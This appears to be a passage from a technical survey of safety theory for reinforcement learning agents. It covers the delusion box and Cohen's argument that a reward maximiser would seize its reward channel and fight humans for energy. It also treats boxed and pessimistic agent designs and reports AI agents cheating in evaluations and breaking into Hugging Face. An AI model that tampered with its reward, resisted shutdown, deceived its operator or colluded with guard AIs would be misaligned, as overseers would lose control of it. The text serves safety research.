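The comparison favours Mentee, since its mentor had information that the other agents lacked. The comparison also left out a plain Bayes-optimal agent, which might have avoided many of the traps through caution alone. Mentee's deferral rate fell slowly, so the mentor sometimes led it away from rewards it had already found.

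Only Mentee's exploration is safe. If the robot's odds were reversed, with a weight of 0.8 on the model that predicts a reward of 1, Mentee would value turning right at 0.8 and might turn right without asking. Mentee learns about the world only from what it observes, so it does not treat a mentor's refusal to turn right as evidence about what lies there. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that poor generalisation could destroy the agent in this way.

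Cohen and colleagues compare the mentor's role to that of parents, who try to arrange a child's surroundings so that mistakes lead to a broken arm rather than a broken neck. Some of Mentee's false beliefs may survive, because removing them all would require trying everything. Cohen and colleagues knew of no guarantee that is stronger than matching the mentor, holds in all computable worlds, and does not lead to destruction or incapacitation.

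## The argument that a reward maximiser would seize control of its reward

Mentee relies on its mentor to avoid dangerous experiments, but a reward maximiser can also do harm even when its beliefs are true. Reward reaches an agent through physical equipment, such as a sensor, a cable and a memory chip. An agent that understands this equipment may find that taking control of it brings more reward than doing its task. Researchers call this reward tampering or wireheading.

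### The delusion box

According to the reference entry *Delusion Box*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, argued that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel. The entry is named after a thought experiment in Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), in which everything the agent observes, including its reward, first passes through a box that the agent can program. The box initially changes nothing. It represents any means of altering one's own inputs, such as reprogramming the hardware that gives out reward. AIXI can represent a delusion box because the box changes only what the agent receives, but it cannot represent a magnet that changes how it chooses.

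A reward maximiser programs the box to output a reward of 1 at every step. Ring and Orseau calculate how sure of the box it has to be. Let $P$ be the agent's probability that the box exists, and $\bar r$ the reward per step that it expects from honest work if the box exists. To make tampering as unattractive as possible, suppose that in a world without a box, honest work earns 1 and an attempt to tamper earns 0. Tampering is then worth $P$ and honest work is worth $P\bar r + (1-P)$, so the agent tampers once

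$$P > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}.$$

An agent that expects a reward of 0.5 from honest work tampers when it is more than two-thirds sure of the box, while one that expects 0.9 has to be about 91% sure.

Agents with other aims use the box too. Ring and Orseau consider one that wants to observe a particular goal as early as possible, where each step of delay halves the goal's value. If it can fake the right observations in three steps but would need ten to earn them, it will use the box even if it assigns the box a probability of only 1%. An agent that wants to predict its inputs uses the box to make them predictable. Only an agent that seeks knowledge leaves the box alone, since it learns nothing from signals it wrote itself. Ring and Orseau conclude that such an agent may be the best basis for general AI. It would work as designed, but it would have no reason to avoid informative experiments that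 harm people.

Ring and Orseau then let the environment rewrite the agent's program. In a simple case, the agent either keeps its program or turns into a "simpleton" that never varies its action and sets the box to output a reward of 0. As long as the original program survives, the agent can set its reward to 1. The best reward maximiser therefore acts exactly like an agent whose only aim is to survive. Ring and Orseau argue this for a special case and do not claim a general theorem, but the later argument about conflict with humans also relies on the idea that an agent with a perfect source of reward still has something to protect.

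### A box, a camera and two hypotheses

Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has already learned enough to believe in the delusion box. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, give a reason to expect this belief. They argue that an agent which learns about its goal from a signal can never separate the signal from what it represents.

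Cohen and Hutter explain the argument for general readers in *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, an article in The Conversation. In their example, a magic box displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera points at the display, and the agent receives the number in the image as its reward. The box is always right, so the example sets aside the difficulty of measuring what people value.

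The agent has to work out what determines its reward. It could be the number on the box or the number the camera sees. Cohen calls these hypotheses the distal and the proximal model, because the camera is closer to the agent's own computation. As long as nothing comes between the box and the camera, both models predict every reward correctly, so the agent's weights on them don't change. If it starts with a weight of 0.8 on the box and 0.2 on the camera, it still has those weights after a million steps.

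The agent can test the two hypotheses by writing a 1 on a sheet of paper and holding it in front of the camera while the box displays 0.7. The box hypothesis predicts a reward of 0.7, and the camera hypothesis predicts a reward of 1. Because the equipment reads the reward from the image, the agent receives 1 and drops the box hypothesis. From then on, it has reason to control the camera's input instead of improving the world.

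The agent decides whether to run this test by the same calculation it uses for looking through the keyholes. Suppose that honest work earns 0.7 per step, that the agent expects no reward on the step it spends testing, and that control of the camera would bring a reward of 1 at every later step. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a weight of 20% on the camera hypothesis, honest work has a value of 0.7 and testing first has a value of $0.99 \times (0.8 \times 0.7 + 0.2 \times 1)$, about 0.75, so the agent tests. It would test at any weight above about 2.4%.

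Tampering increases the reward only if the camera hypothesis is true. If reward depended on the box, the piece of paper would hide the display without changing the reward. The agent could then test the camera hypothesis against others, such as the hypothesis that reward is the number in the cable or in a memory cell. Each test can refute a hypothesis about something further from the agent, but no test can refute the hypothesis that reward is whatever arrives at the end of the channel, because that is always true.

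The agent ends up with the wrong goal even though the magic box measures exactly the right thing. *Environmental goals* describes the same difficulty using an AI that places a television screen in front of its own sensor. A badly chosen reward is a different problem, such as when points lead a boat in a racing game to collect bonus items instead of finishing the race.

In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, a host suggested occasionally covering the camera during training and telling the agent that those rewards don't count. Cohen replied that the designers would need a physical way to tell it, such as a button. The agent could then believe that reward is what the camera sees unless someone has pressed the button, which would fit everything it had observed. This hypothesis is slightly more complicated than the one without the button,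 so Cohen thinks it is worth studying whether designers could make tampering hypotheses too complicated for the agent to consider.

Others have tried to define the goal so that a false signal gains the agent nothing. Bill Hibbard proposed that the agent judge outcomes by its model of the world instead of by its inputs, and *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* defends this proposal. It requires an accurate model, but an agent without one has more basic problems than wireheading, such as mistaking one object for another. Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, describe an agent that judges possible futures by its current reward function and so has no reason to change that function. Cohen replies in a follow-up essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, that this agent could still tamper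 with the observations it feeds into the function. To prevent that too, the designers would have to write a correct model of the world by hand.

### Six assumptions

Cohen's essay restates the six assumptions behind the 2022 argument and gives odds that each would fail. The odds apply to extremely advanced agents whose developers have not tried to avoid the assumptions. Cohen deliberately made the odds optimistic, giving the argument a generous chance of failing.

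| Assumption | Cohen's odds of failure |
|---|---|
| The agent forms hypotheses about its unknown environment at least as well as people do | 10% that it fails for at least 5% of agents |
| The agent weighs the costs and benefits of learning and acts rationally on the result | 40% that it fails for at least 40% |
| The agent has no large built-in bias against the hypothesis that reward is a physical signal | 25% that it fails for at least 35% |
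| The agent can test that hypothesis against the intended one at little cost | 30% that it fails for at least 30% |
| If no theoretical argument could rule out an achievement, an agent with enough possible actions can probably manage it | 15% that it fails for at least 10% |
| A sufficiently advanced agent can beat a weaker one in any game it is possible to win | 5% that it fails for at least 1% |

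The assumptions about hypotheses, rational learning, bias and the small loss of reward from testing imply that an agent will discover that tampering increases its reward. Together with the assumptions about what is achievable and about winning games, they imply that tampering would bring the agent into conflict with humans.

Cohen combined these odds with guesses about laws, enforcement and how cautious developers would be. He concluded that if someone deploys human-level AI by 2070, there is at least a 39% chance that AI will eventually cause an existential catastrophe. The figure is a minimum because he counted the possible routes to survival as if they never overlapped, which makes survival look more likely. The inputs are still one person's judgements, and the argument is more useful than the percentage because critics can identify exactly which assumption they dispute.

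### Whether trained systems pursue reward

The assumption about hypotheses has drawn the most criticism. Cohen defends it with the example of an agent that must play a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, the agent must spend the first few rounds of each game finding out what raises the score, then use what it found. He argues that an agent with this skill would apply it outside video games too, and that nobody should expect a system to be far better than any person at collecting reward unless it is trying to collect it.

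Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argues that trained systems do not optimise reward. In much of current practice, reward changes a network's parameters to make the preceding behaviour more likely, and the network need not represent reward at all. A robot rewarded for tidying might acquire the goal of tidy rooms, and would then have no reason to use a device that sets its reward to 1 but leaves the rooms untidy. The host of Hear This Idea illustrated this with a breeder who, in each generation, breeds from whichever of ten puppies is best at some task. The dogs become very good at the task, but none of them learns that a selection process exists.

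A common argument for Turner's view is that people do not spend their lives maximising dopamine, the brain chemical that scientists associate with reward. Cohen answers that this would matter only if people got all their goals from reinforcement learning. He points out that many human desires are innate, such as sexual attraction, which appears before any experience that could have reinforced it. Another argument compares training with evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes but produced few who consciously pursue that aim. Cohen replies that evolution is slow and can test a trait only in situations that arise. It has had no time to adapt people to sperm banks. A training algorithm with a model of the world could also test a policy in imagined situations and remove habits that would fail to bring reward there.

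These replies explain how training could produce a reward maximiser, but do not show that it usually will. An algorithm without a world-model cannot run the imagined tests, and much of current training is model-free.

In the online discussion, critics of the essay raised the narrower objection that an agent can study where reward comes from without wanting reward for its own sake. Someone who plays a video game may watch the score closely and still not want points gained by cheating. The player learns from observation how to reach the goal, but the goal stays fixed. Cohen conceded that he had not worded the assumption clearly enough. He had meant it to imply that the agent deliberately models the origin of its reward. But he maintained that the agent's deeper motive makes no difference. If Edward Snowden tried to enter the White House, one could predict his arrest without knowing why he wanted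 to go in.

The comparison works only if the agent pursues reward wherever it can get it, including through the camera, and critics dispute this. An honest player and a reward maximiser behave alike until they have a chance to cheat. The critics have the better argument, because the video game example shows that a capable agent must model its reward, but not that it must prefer the reward signal to the task.

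In the comments on *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, Turner agrees that AIXI maximises reward in theory, but does not count it as an architecture anyone has produced. The other participant notes that programs like AlphaGo contain a tree search that maximises reward directly, and expects future systems to combine such a search with learned habits. How far the 2022 argument applies to a real system therefore depends on how much of that system's behaviour comes from planning for reward.

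### Bias, foresight and the cost of a test

An agent that plans for reward may still favour the intended goal so strongly that it never tests the alternative. Cohen accepts that this is likely for an agent that has only ever played chess. The hypothesis "the world is a chessboard, and winning brings reward" is far simpler than one that describes the Earth, a computer on it that simulates chess, and a memory cell that records wins.

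The universal prior makes the size of the necessary bias easy to calculate. In the example of the box and the camera, the agent tests the camera hypothesis only if it is at most five bits longer than the box hypothesis. With a discount factor of 0.9999 instead of 0.99, the limit is twelve bits. A gap of a few hundred bits would thus deter even an extremely patient agent, unless the test required giving up almost no reward.

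The gap is probably much smaller for an agent that works in the real world. Such an agent already has to model cameras and computers, so the two hypotheses need only refer to different parts of the same model. Cohen also expects developers to start many agents from pre-trained models of the world, which would contain these details. He compares an agent that dismisses the camera hypothesis without evidence to a dogmatic person, and thinks this dogmatism would make it less capable in general. But an agent could in principle be dogmatic about this question alone. Leike and Hutter's dogmatic priors show that a few bits of bias can permanently keep AIXI from trying something, and their construction would allow a designer to use such a bias for safety. The bias would be hard to specify, though, for a goal that nobody can write down.

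The assumption of rational learning has known exceptions, one of which Cohen designed. An agent that expects the worst from untried actions may refuse to run the test, and an agent that imitates people has no reason to run it.

A short-sighted agent can also decide against the test. With a discount factor of 0.9, the agent in the example values testing at 0.68 and honest work at 0.7, so it keeps working. The test may also be impossible. Cohen describes an agent that stops seeing its reward at some point, knows this, and goes on maximising the reward it would have received. Since the two hypotheses no longer predict different observations, the agent can never refute either, so it tries to maximise reward under both. It might keep a card with a 1 on it in front of the camera, and devote vast resources both to protecting the card and to raising the number on the box. Because the agent can no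 longer correct its understanding of the goal, Cohen expects few developers to choose this design without a special reason.

### From tampering to conflict

A sheet of paper in front of a camera harms nobody, but the agent's efforts to protect its reward are dangerous. People might remove the paper or switch the agent off, and an asteroid might destroy the camera. The agent can always use more energy to make such events less likely. Raising the probability of permanent full reward from 0.999999 to 0.9999999 adds less than a millionth to its value, but a strict maximiser has no better use for the energy. People also need that energy, for example to grow food. In The Conversation, Cohen and Hutter conclude that an agent able to win the competition for energy would leave none for human survival.

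This step relies on exact maximisation as well as on the two assumptions about power. Leike and Hutter's approximations of AIXI can follow any policy within a small margin of the best. An agent with a fixed margin of one in a million would have no reason to take the last precaution in the example, but also no reason not to. The margin therefore removes an incentive for conflict without making the agent safe.

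The assumption about what is achievable puts the burden of proof on whoever claims that an agent cannot take power. That rule is sensible for engineers deciding whether to switch on a machine, but it is weaker as a forecast, because a lack of proof that something is impossible does not show that an agent could do it. Cohen limits the claim to agents far more capable than people, and does not extend it to agents that only match human ability, or even Einstein's.

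He argues that the usual safeguards would fail against an agent strong enough to win. It could secretly start another program to protect its reward, so switching off the original would no longer help. If people used other advanced AIs as guards, the agent could offer to secure maximum reward for them all, and the guards would have no reason to refuse. This assumes that the guards are reward maximisers too, so it does not cover guards that imitate people, although they might not be capable enough to stop the agent.

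AI agents do cheat in tests. NIST, the US standards agency, has found agents solving tasks with information the designers did not intend them to have, though it warns that its counts show only the cases it detected. In a larger incident in July 2026, OpenAI agents in a security evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports that the agents set up a message board and pursued a wide range of "cheating R&D". It also warns that it had to leave much of its analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. Such evidence shows that training can produce agents that put a measured result ahead of the intended task. It cannot show that they plan for reward, because Turner's account also predicts cheating if cheating earned reward during training. A better test would offer an agent a new way to raise its own reward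 that served neither its task nor any habit from training. A low rate of cheating would not refute Cohen either, since an agent that expects people to stop it has reason to behave well. The assumptions about power also remain untested. In *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a list from before the break-in, METR judges that withstanding a determined shutdown was well beyond the agents' observed abilities.

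### An agent in a sealed room

Before the 2022 paper, Cohen had helped to design an agent that would gain nothing from power over the outside world. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter describe this agent, Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2019).

BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It displays text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. It runs in episodes with a time limit and maximises only the current episode's reward, though it can learn from every earlier episode. If the operator presses the button that opens the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and the reward for all remaining steps is 0. BoMAI can therefore affect the outside world only after it has received all the reward it is maximising.

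Older proposals to put an AI in a box let people outside talk to it, so the AI could persuade one of them to act for it while it was still collecting reward. In its sealed room, BoMAI could persuade only the operator, who cannot act on the outside world until the episode is over.

Like Mentee, BoMAI sometimes defers to a human mentor, and is more likely to do so when it expects to gain more information, but it defers for a whole episode at a time. In other episodes, it follows the best plan according to its single most probable world-model, whereas AIXI averages over all its world-models. Cohen and colleagues prove that the squared probabilities of deferring have a finite expected sum over all episodes. A constant probability of 10% would add 0.01 to the sum every episode, without limit, so BoMAI must come to defer less often. As with Mentee, the agent's expected reward eventually at least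 matches the mentor's, provided that the true world and the mentor's true policy are among its hypotheses.

The room alone does not make BoMAI safe, because BoMAI might misunderstand where its reward comes from. It could believe that its reward is the number in a certain memory cell of the computer, even if someone later changes that number. As with the box and the camera, this hypothesis fits all past data as well as the correct one if nobody has ever tampered with the memory. BoMAI would then have reason to trick the operator into starting some process outside the room that eventually altered the cell.

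Cohen and colleagues' solution is a prior that penalises memory use. Each world-model is a program that may use only a fixed number of memory cells, $\ell$, while it predicts what happens during an episode. Between episodes its memory is unlimited. The model's prior weight is proportional to $\beta^\ell$, where $\beta$ is a number between 0 and 1. A model in which outside events affect the current reward has to track those events as well as the room, so it should need more memory than a model in which the outside world stands still during an episode. If $\beta$ is 0.5, needing 20 extra cells reduces a model's weight to about a millionth of what it would otherwise be.

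A world-model is benign if the rewards it predicts for an episode do not depend on outside events that the agent's actions in that episode caused. Cohen and colleagues prove that as $\beta$ approaches zero, the probability that BoMAI eventually plans only with benign models approaches 1. The proof assumes that every sufficiently accurate non-benign model needs more memory than the true one. As evidence, they found that among better-than-average programs on a public reinforcement learning leaderboard, those for larger environments used more memory. This fits the assumption but is far from showing that it holds for models of the whole world.

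The guarantee also sets no limit on how many episodes pass before BoMAI settles on benign models, and until then it might act on a dangerous one. A smaller $\beta$ makes eventual safety more likely but could slow learning, because it also penalises the true model relative to crude models that need less memory. The guarantee also requires that no information escapes the room and that nobody tampers with the computer. BoMAI is far from practical as it stands, since it has to simulate the entire world under a vast number of hypotheses. Cohen and colleagues offer it as a design from which others might build a practical version.

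BoMAI's answers may not be true, either. The operator rewards answers that seem right, so BoMAI has an incentive to be convincing, and to be correct only as far as the operator can tell the difference. Cohen and colleagues accept this because they do not consider such deception dangerous. If an answer proves faulty, a better-informed team can go back in and ask for the strongest case against the next one. But people outside may act on a bad answer before anyone finds the fault. Although BoMAI would gain nothing from the resulting harm, it would also have had no incentive to prevent it.

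BoMAI can be useful only through what its operator understands, so it could not run a factory or control a robot outside the room. Cohen expects few developers to accept this limit unless they are trying to avoid reward tampering or the law requires physical containment.

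## The pessimistic reinforcement learner, 2020

Unlike BoMAI, some agents act in the outside world, and their designers cannot list in advance every way they might do harm. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed a reinforcement learner for this situation. It forms and updates its beliefs as AIXI does, but it judges each plan by the worst result that its more probable world-models predict. Such an agent would explore very little on its own, so it can also let a mentor choose the action.

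### The worst case among the likely world-models

At each step the agent ranks its world-models by posterior weight. It takes them from the top until their combined weight exceeds a fixed share $\beta$ of the total, where $\beta$ is between 0 and 1. These models form the top set, written $\mathcal{M}_t^\beta$. The agent then follows the policy

$$\pi^\beta_t = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \min_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}_t^\beta} V_\nu^\pi(h_{<t}).$$

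For every policy, the agent finds the model in the top set where that policy does worst. The policy's value in that model is its pessimistic value. The agent picks the policy with the highest pessimistic value, takes one action, updates its weights and starts again. Within each model, it still averages over chance events, as AIXI does. The idea came from Sunehag and Hutter's optimistic agents, which take the best case over a set of models.

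Suppose three world-models remain and the agent can choose between a familiar action and a novel one. The table gives the value of each action in each model.

| World-model | Posterior weight | Familiar action | Novel action |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.90 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Second | 0.07 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Third | 0.03 | 0.6 | 0 |

AIXI values the novel action at $0.90 \times 0.9 + 0.07 \times 0.8 + 0.03 \times 0 = 0.866$ and takes it. With $\beta = 0.95$, the pessimist's top set contains the first two models, whose combined weight is 0.97. The worst case for the novel action is 0.8, so the pessimist takes it too. With $\beta = 0.98$, the top set must include all three models. The worst case for the novel action is then 0, so the pessimist takes the familiar one.

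A model's weight only determines whether the model enters the top set. If the third model were in the set, it would have the same effect with a weight of 0.3 as with 0.03. Models outside the set have no effect, so the agent with $\beta = 0.95$, which excludes the third model, ignores a 3% chance of losing everything.

No setting of $\beta$ turns this agent into AIXI. As $\beta$ approaches 1, the agent considers the worst case over more and more models. As $\beta$ approaches 0, only the most probable model is left, and the agent plans as though that model were certain to be true. This can make it more reckless than AIXI. If the three weights were 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and the novel action were worth 0.9 in the first model and nothing in the others, AIXI would value the action at 0.36 and refuse it, while a pessimistic agent with $\beta = 0.3$ would take it because it would consider only the first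 model.

### When the agent asks for help

The agent also has beliefs about the mentor's policy, which it updates only on steps when the mentor acts. To decide whether to defer, it draws one world-model and one mentor policy at random according to its beliefs, as in Thompson sampling. It calculates the value $X$ of following that policy in that model. Let $Y$ be the pessimistic value of the agent's own best policy, and $Z$ a fresh random number that is always positive. The agent defers if

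$$X > Y + Z \quad\text{or}\quad Y = 0.$$

Cohen and Hutter call the second case the zero condition. It means that for every policy, some model in the top set predicts no reward ever again.

They suggest drawing $Z$ uniformly between 0 and 2. Values never exceed 1, so the agent always acts for itself when $Z$ is above 1, unless the zero condition applies. When $Z$ is tiny, even a small advantage for the mentor makes the agent ask. Since $Z$ is never zero or negative, requests become rare once the mentor has no advantage left.

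In the example with $\beta = 0.98$, $Y$ is 0.6. Suppose the agent is sure that the mentor would take the novel action. If it draws the first model, $X$ is 0.9 and it defers with probability $0.3/2 = 0.15$. If it draws the second, it defers with probability 0.1, and if it draws the third, it does not defer. Overall, the agent has about a 14% chance of deferring at each step. When the mentor takes the novel action and a reward arrives, this refutes the third model. The worst case for the novel action rises to 0.8, and from then on the agent takes it without deferring.

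The rule also handles Hutter's heaven and hell example sensibly. In that example, the first action determines all later reward. If both environments are in the top set, each action has a worst case of 0, so the agent asks. This result depends on the definition restricting the agent to deterministic policies. A coin flip would have an expected value of 0.5 in both environments, so an agent that could randomise would assign gambling a positive pessimistic value. Cohen and Hutter justify the restriction on the grounds that some deterministic policy is always optimal. That is true in a single world-model but not for a worst case over several, and here the restriction makes the agent safer.

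Mentee asks for help when it expects to learn from the mentor, whereas the pessimist asks when it thinks the mentor might do much better than its own worst case. Both assume the mentor is always available.

### Matching the mentor

The reward guarantees assume that the agent's hypotheses include the true environment and the mentor's true policy, and that the real rewards never fall below some small positive number. The agent doesn't know about this lower bound and still considers a reward of 0 possible, but because it never receives one, the zero condition applies only finitely often.

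Cohen and Hutter prove that, with probability 1, the value of the pessimistic policy at least matches the mentor's in the limit:

$$\liminf_{t\to\infty}\; V_\mu^{\pi^\beta}(h_{<t}) - V_\mu^{\pi^m}(h_{<t}) \;\ge\; 0,$$

where $\pi^m$ is the mentor's policy. The probability of deferring also goes to zero. This is weaker than an end to all requests. An agent that deferred with probability $1/t$ at step $t$ would ask about 14 times in its first million steps and would never stop completely.

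The proof first shows that every world-model in the top set eventually agrees with the true one about the consequences of the agent's actual behaviour, because any model that keeps making worse predictions than the true one loses its weight. A pessimist therefore stops being wrong about its own policy. The proof must then show that it cannot stay wrong forever about the mentor's policy.

Suppose the mentor's value exceeds the agent's by some fixed margin infinitely often. The true world-model and the mentor's true policy always keep some weight, so the agent keeps drawing them, and sometimes $Z$ is smaller than the margin. The agent therefore defers infinitely often, occasionally for long stretches, and its top set becomes accurate about the first $k$ steps of the mentor's behaviour, for any $k$. If those steps brought more reward, a policy that copied them would have a higher pessimistic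 value and the agent would follow it. The mentor's advantage must then come from rewards more than $k$ steps away. But rewards beyond the effective horizon add almost nothing to the value, so for large enough $k$ the advantage would fall below the margin, which contradicts the assumption.

Like asymptotic optimality, this guarantee compares policies only from the agent's current position. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) groups it with guarantees that ignore earlier errors. Protection against traps has to come from the second main result.

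### Respecting precedent

An event $E$ is a condition on histories that end with an action. It happens at step $t$ if the history up to and including the agent's action $a_t$ satisfies the condition. By the theorem, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to make $E$ happen, so either the mentor chooses the action that first causes it or it never happens.

The designers can leave $E$ undefined as long as the agent's world-models are complex enough to detect it. If the agent considers every world-model that a program can run in polynomial time, the theorem covers every event that a program can recognise in polynomial time. Polynomial time means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of steps. In a forum post summarising the paper, Cohen (michaelcohen, 2020) gives the example "Everyone is probably about to be dead". Nobody knows how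 to write that condition as a formula, but the designers would only need an upper limit on how hard it is to compute.

The proof uses a world-model $\mu_E$ that copies the true environment $\mu$ until $E$ happens and then gives a reward of 0 forever. A program for $\mu_E$ runs the program for $\mu$ and checks at each step whether $E$ has happened, so $\mu_E$ is also among the agent's hypotheses. Its prior weight is $c_E\, w(\mu)$. The ratio of its weight to that of $\mu$ stays at $c_E$ until $E$ happens, because the two models make identical predictions until then.

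Suppose the weight of $\mu_E$ is greater than $1-\beta$. The models outside the top set have a combined weight of less than $1-\beta$, so $\mu_E$ must be in the top set. Any policy whose next action causes $E$ then has a pessimistic value of 0. If another policy has a positive pessimistic value, the agent prefers it. If none does, the zero condition applies and the agent defers. The agent does not cause $E$ itself in either case.

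The argument can fail only if the weight of $\mu_E$ falls to $1-\beta$ or below. The weight of the true environment would then have to fall in the same proportion, which can happen when chance produces misleading data. For example, the two probabilistic models from the beginning could have weights of 0.8 and 0.2, with the 5-bit model, which has weight 0.2, being true. This model gives a 1 a probability of 0.9. Its weight rises to about 0.69 after a 1 and falls to about 0.027 after a 0. The reciprocals of these weights are 1.44 and 37. Their average, weighted by the probability of each outcome, is $0.9 \times 1.44 + 0.1 \times 37 = 5$, which is the reciprocal of the weight before the observation.

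The reciprocal of the true model's weight therefore behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. A gambler who starts with \$5 and cannot go into debt has at most a 1% chance of ever holding \$500. In the same way, the true model's weight has at most a 1% chance of ever falling to a hundredth of its starting value, and at most a $1/c$ chance of falling by a factor of $c$. The weight of $\mu_E$ starts at $c_E\, w(\mu)$ and must fall to $1-\beta$ before the agent can cause $E$. The probability that the agent never causes $E$ for the first time is then at least

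$$1 - \frac{1-\beta}{c_E\, w(\mu)}.$$

This holds from the agent's first step onward, whereas the reward guarantee holds only in the limit.

### The price

Suppose the true environment has a prior weight of $2^{-20}$ and $c_E$ is $2^{-10}$, as if adding the warning about $E$ took ten bits. To keep the probability of failure below 1%, the designers need

$$1-\beta \;\le\; 0.01 \times 2^{-30} \;\approx\; 9 \times 10^{-12},$$

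so $\beta$ must have more than eleven nines after the decimal point. Twenty bits is also a very short description of a world. With 1,000 bits, $1-\beta$ would have to be about $10^{-306}$.

Cohen and Hutter reply that the factor $w(\mu)$ is less of a problem than it looks. The mentor can choose all the actions for an initial period, and the agent can then use its posterior as its new prior. If this raised the weight of the true environment to one half, $1-\beta$ could be about 5 in a million. But this training cannot improve $c_E$, because the true environment and the warning make the same predictions until $E$ happens. An event that takes many bits to describe therefore still requires a $\beta$ extremely close to 1.

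The theorem also concerns one chosen event, not all events at once. The failure bounds for two events add up, and no single value of $\beta$ gives a useful bound for every event, however complicated. The theorem covers only the action that immediately satisfies the condition. If the agent lights a long fuse, the theorem applied to "there has been an explosion" may apply too late, since by then any action would satisfy the condition. The designers need it to cover "the agent has just done something that will probably lead to an explosion". Cohen's post points out that this condition is an event too, but it may be harder to compute than the explosion itself, in which case the agent needs a richer class of world-models.

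Even with a moderate $\beta$, the agent is a definition, not a practical program. Cohen and Hutter give an algorithm for a version of it, but its planning step considers every possible sequence of actions and percepts up to a horizon. The algorithm also takes the minimum over models again at each imagined step, which can make it more pessimistic than the definition. For example, if one model predicts rewards of 1 and then 0, and another predicts 0 and then 1, the total is 1 under both, but a planner that separately assumes the worse model at each step expects a total of 0.

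Cohen suggests training an adversary as a practical approximation. Given the agent's plan, the adversary would search for a simple world-model that fits the past but predicts that the plan will turn out badly. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) makes the agent pessimistic in a simpler way, by widening the range of rewards it thinks possible.

### Why novelty has no value to the agent

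If $E$ is "the agent takes an action that the mentor would never take", the mentor cannot cause $E$ by definition. A corollary of the theorem is therefore that, as the agent's pessimism $\beta$ approaches 1, the agent probably never takes such an action. This covers only actions that the mentor has no chance of taking. If the mentor would press a button even once in a billion times, the corollary gives no protection against the agent pressing it.

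The second corollary is that, with the same high probability, any policy that starts by causing an unprecedented event has zero pessimistic value, so the agent cannot gain by causing one as a step towards something else. This applies to reward tampering, such as covering a camera or seizing a keyboard, if nobody has done it before.

The magic box and camera example shows how this works without an extreme $\beta$. With weights of 0.8 on the box hypothesis and 0.2 on the camera hypothesis, AIXI would run the sheet-of-paper test. A pessimist with the same weights and $\beta = 0.9$ has both hypotheses in its top set. Under the box hypothesis, the test loses one step's reward and gains nothing, so its value is $0.99 \times 0.7 = 0.693$. Honest work has a value of 0.7 under both hypotheses, so the agent keeps working.

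It does so only while the box hypothesis stays in the top set. If the weights were reversed and $\beta$ were 0.5, the camera hypothesis would be the only one in the set, and the agent would cover the camera. In his post, Cohen conjectures that preventing tampering takes a much lower $\beta$ than the theorem requires for preventing a general catastrophe. The paper is more guarded, treating both the worry about tampering and the reassurance as informal arguments and recommending that the worry be taken more seriously.

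### The coin-flip mentor

An extremely pessimistic agent can do more than copy its mentor. Cohen and Hutter give an example in which the mentor chooses between heads and tails by flipping a fair coin. Heads gives a reward of 1 and tails gives 0.5, so the mentor averages 0.75. They prove that the agent's long-run share of heads stays above one half with probability 1, whatever the value of $\beta$.

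The agent's value must eventually be at least 0.75 at every step. If it chooses tails and then alternates between heads and tails, its value from that first step is about 0.737 with a discount factor of 0.9, because the lower reward comes first and counts for more. To do as well as the mentor, the agent must follow each tails with enough heads to outnumber the tails before long.

The guaranteed difference is small. With a discount factor of 0.9, the proof guarantees at least about 51% heads, although an agent that knew the rewards would always choose heads. Still, an observer who counts long enough will become 99% certain that the coin is biased, which would probably never happen if the mentor made every choice.

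The event "the observer becomes 99% certain" is unprecedented, and it happens with probability 1. This is consistent with the precedent theorem, which allows the mentor to cause an event for the first time. If $\beta$ is close enough to 1, the mentor probably makes the toss that convinces the observer.

The example partly explains why someone would prefer this agent to one that imitates the mentor, but it shows the agent can do better only in a game with two actions. For anything larger, Cohen and Hutter argue informally that if people often fail to notice patterns that their own observations make 99% certain, a 99% pessimistic agent could use those patterns to outperform a human mentor. They tentatively think that people miss such patterns very often.

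### Earlier worst-case methods

Worst-case planning in reinforcement learning dates back at least to Heger (1994). *Consideration of Risk in Reinforcement Learning* introduced an algorithm that learns the worst total return each action can lead to, assuming that every chance event turns out as badly as possible. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) reproduces an example of Heger's in which one policy has an expected return of about 311 and another has a certain return of 310. Heger's criterion chooses the second policy because bad luck can cut the first policy's return to about 44.

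That looks reasonable when the sacrifice is one unit, but the same rule gives full weight to any possible mishap, however unlikely. Chris Gaskett tested Heger's algorithm in 2003 in a simulated world with a cliff and random movement. García and Fernández report his finding that such extreme pessimism can do more harm than good. Gaskett proposed a compromise in which the agent values its next position partly by the best action available there and partly by the worst. His mixing parameter is also called $\beta$, but it isn't a share of belief. At 0.5 his agent was still about as pessimistic as Heger's, though it sometimes reached the goal. It stayed so pessimistic because, if the worst action at every step leads over the cliff, each step halves the value of the goal, and a goal ten steps away is worth about a thousandth of its reward.

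Cohen and Hutter's pessimist would accept the risk of a mishap if its models all gave it the same low probability. In this it resembles robust planning, which assumes the worst about the probabilities but not about the outcomes drawn from them. Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, consider a world with finitely many states whose transition probabilities are known only to lie in some set, and find the policy with the best worst case over that set. When the set contains the probabilities that fit the data well enough, this takes almost no more computation than ordinary planning. In their route-planning example, the robust policy had a much better worst-case travel time even when the size of the set was a crude guess.

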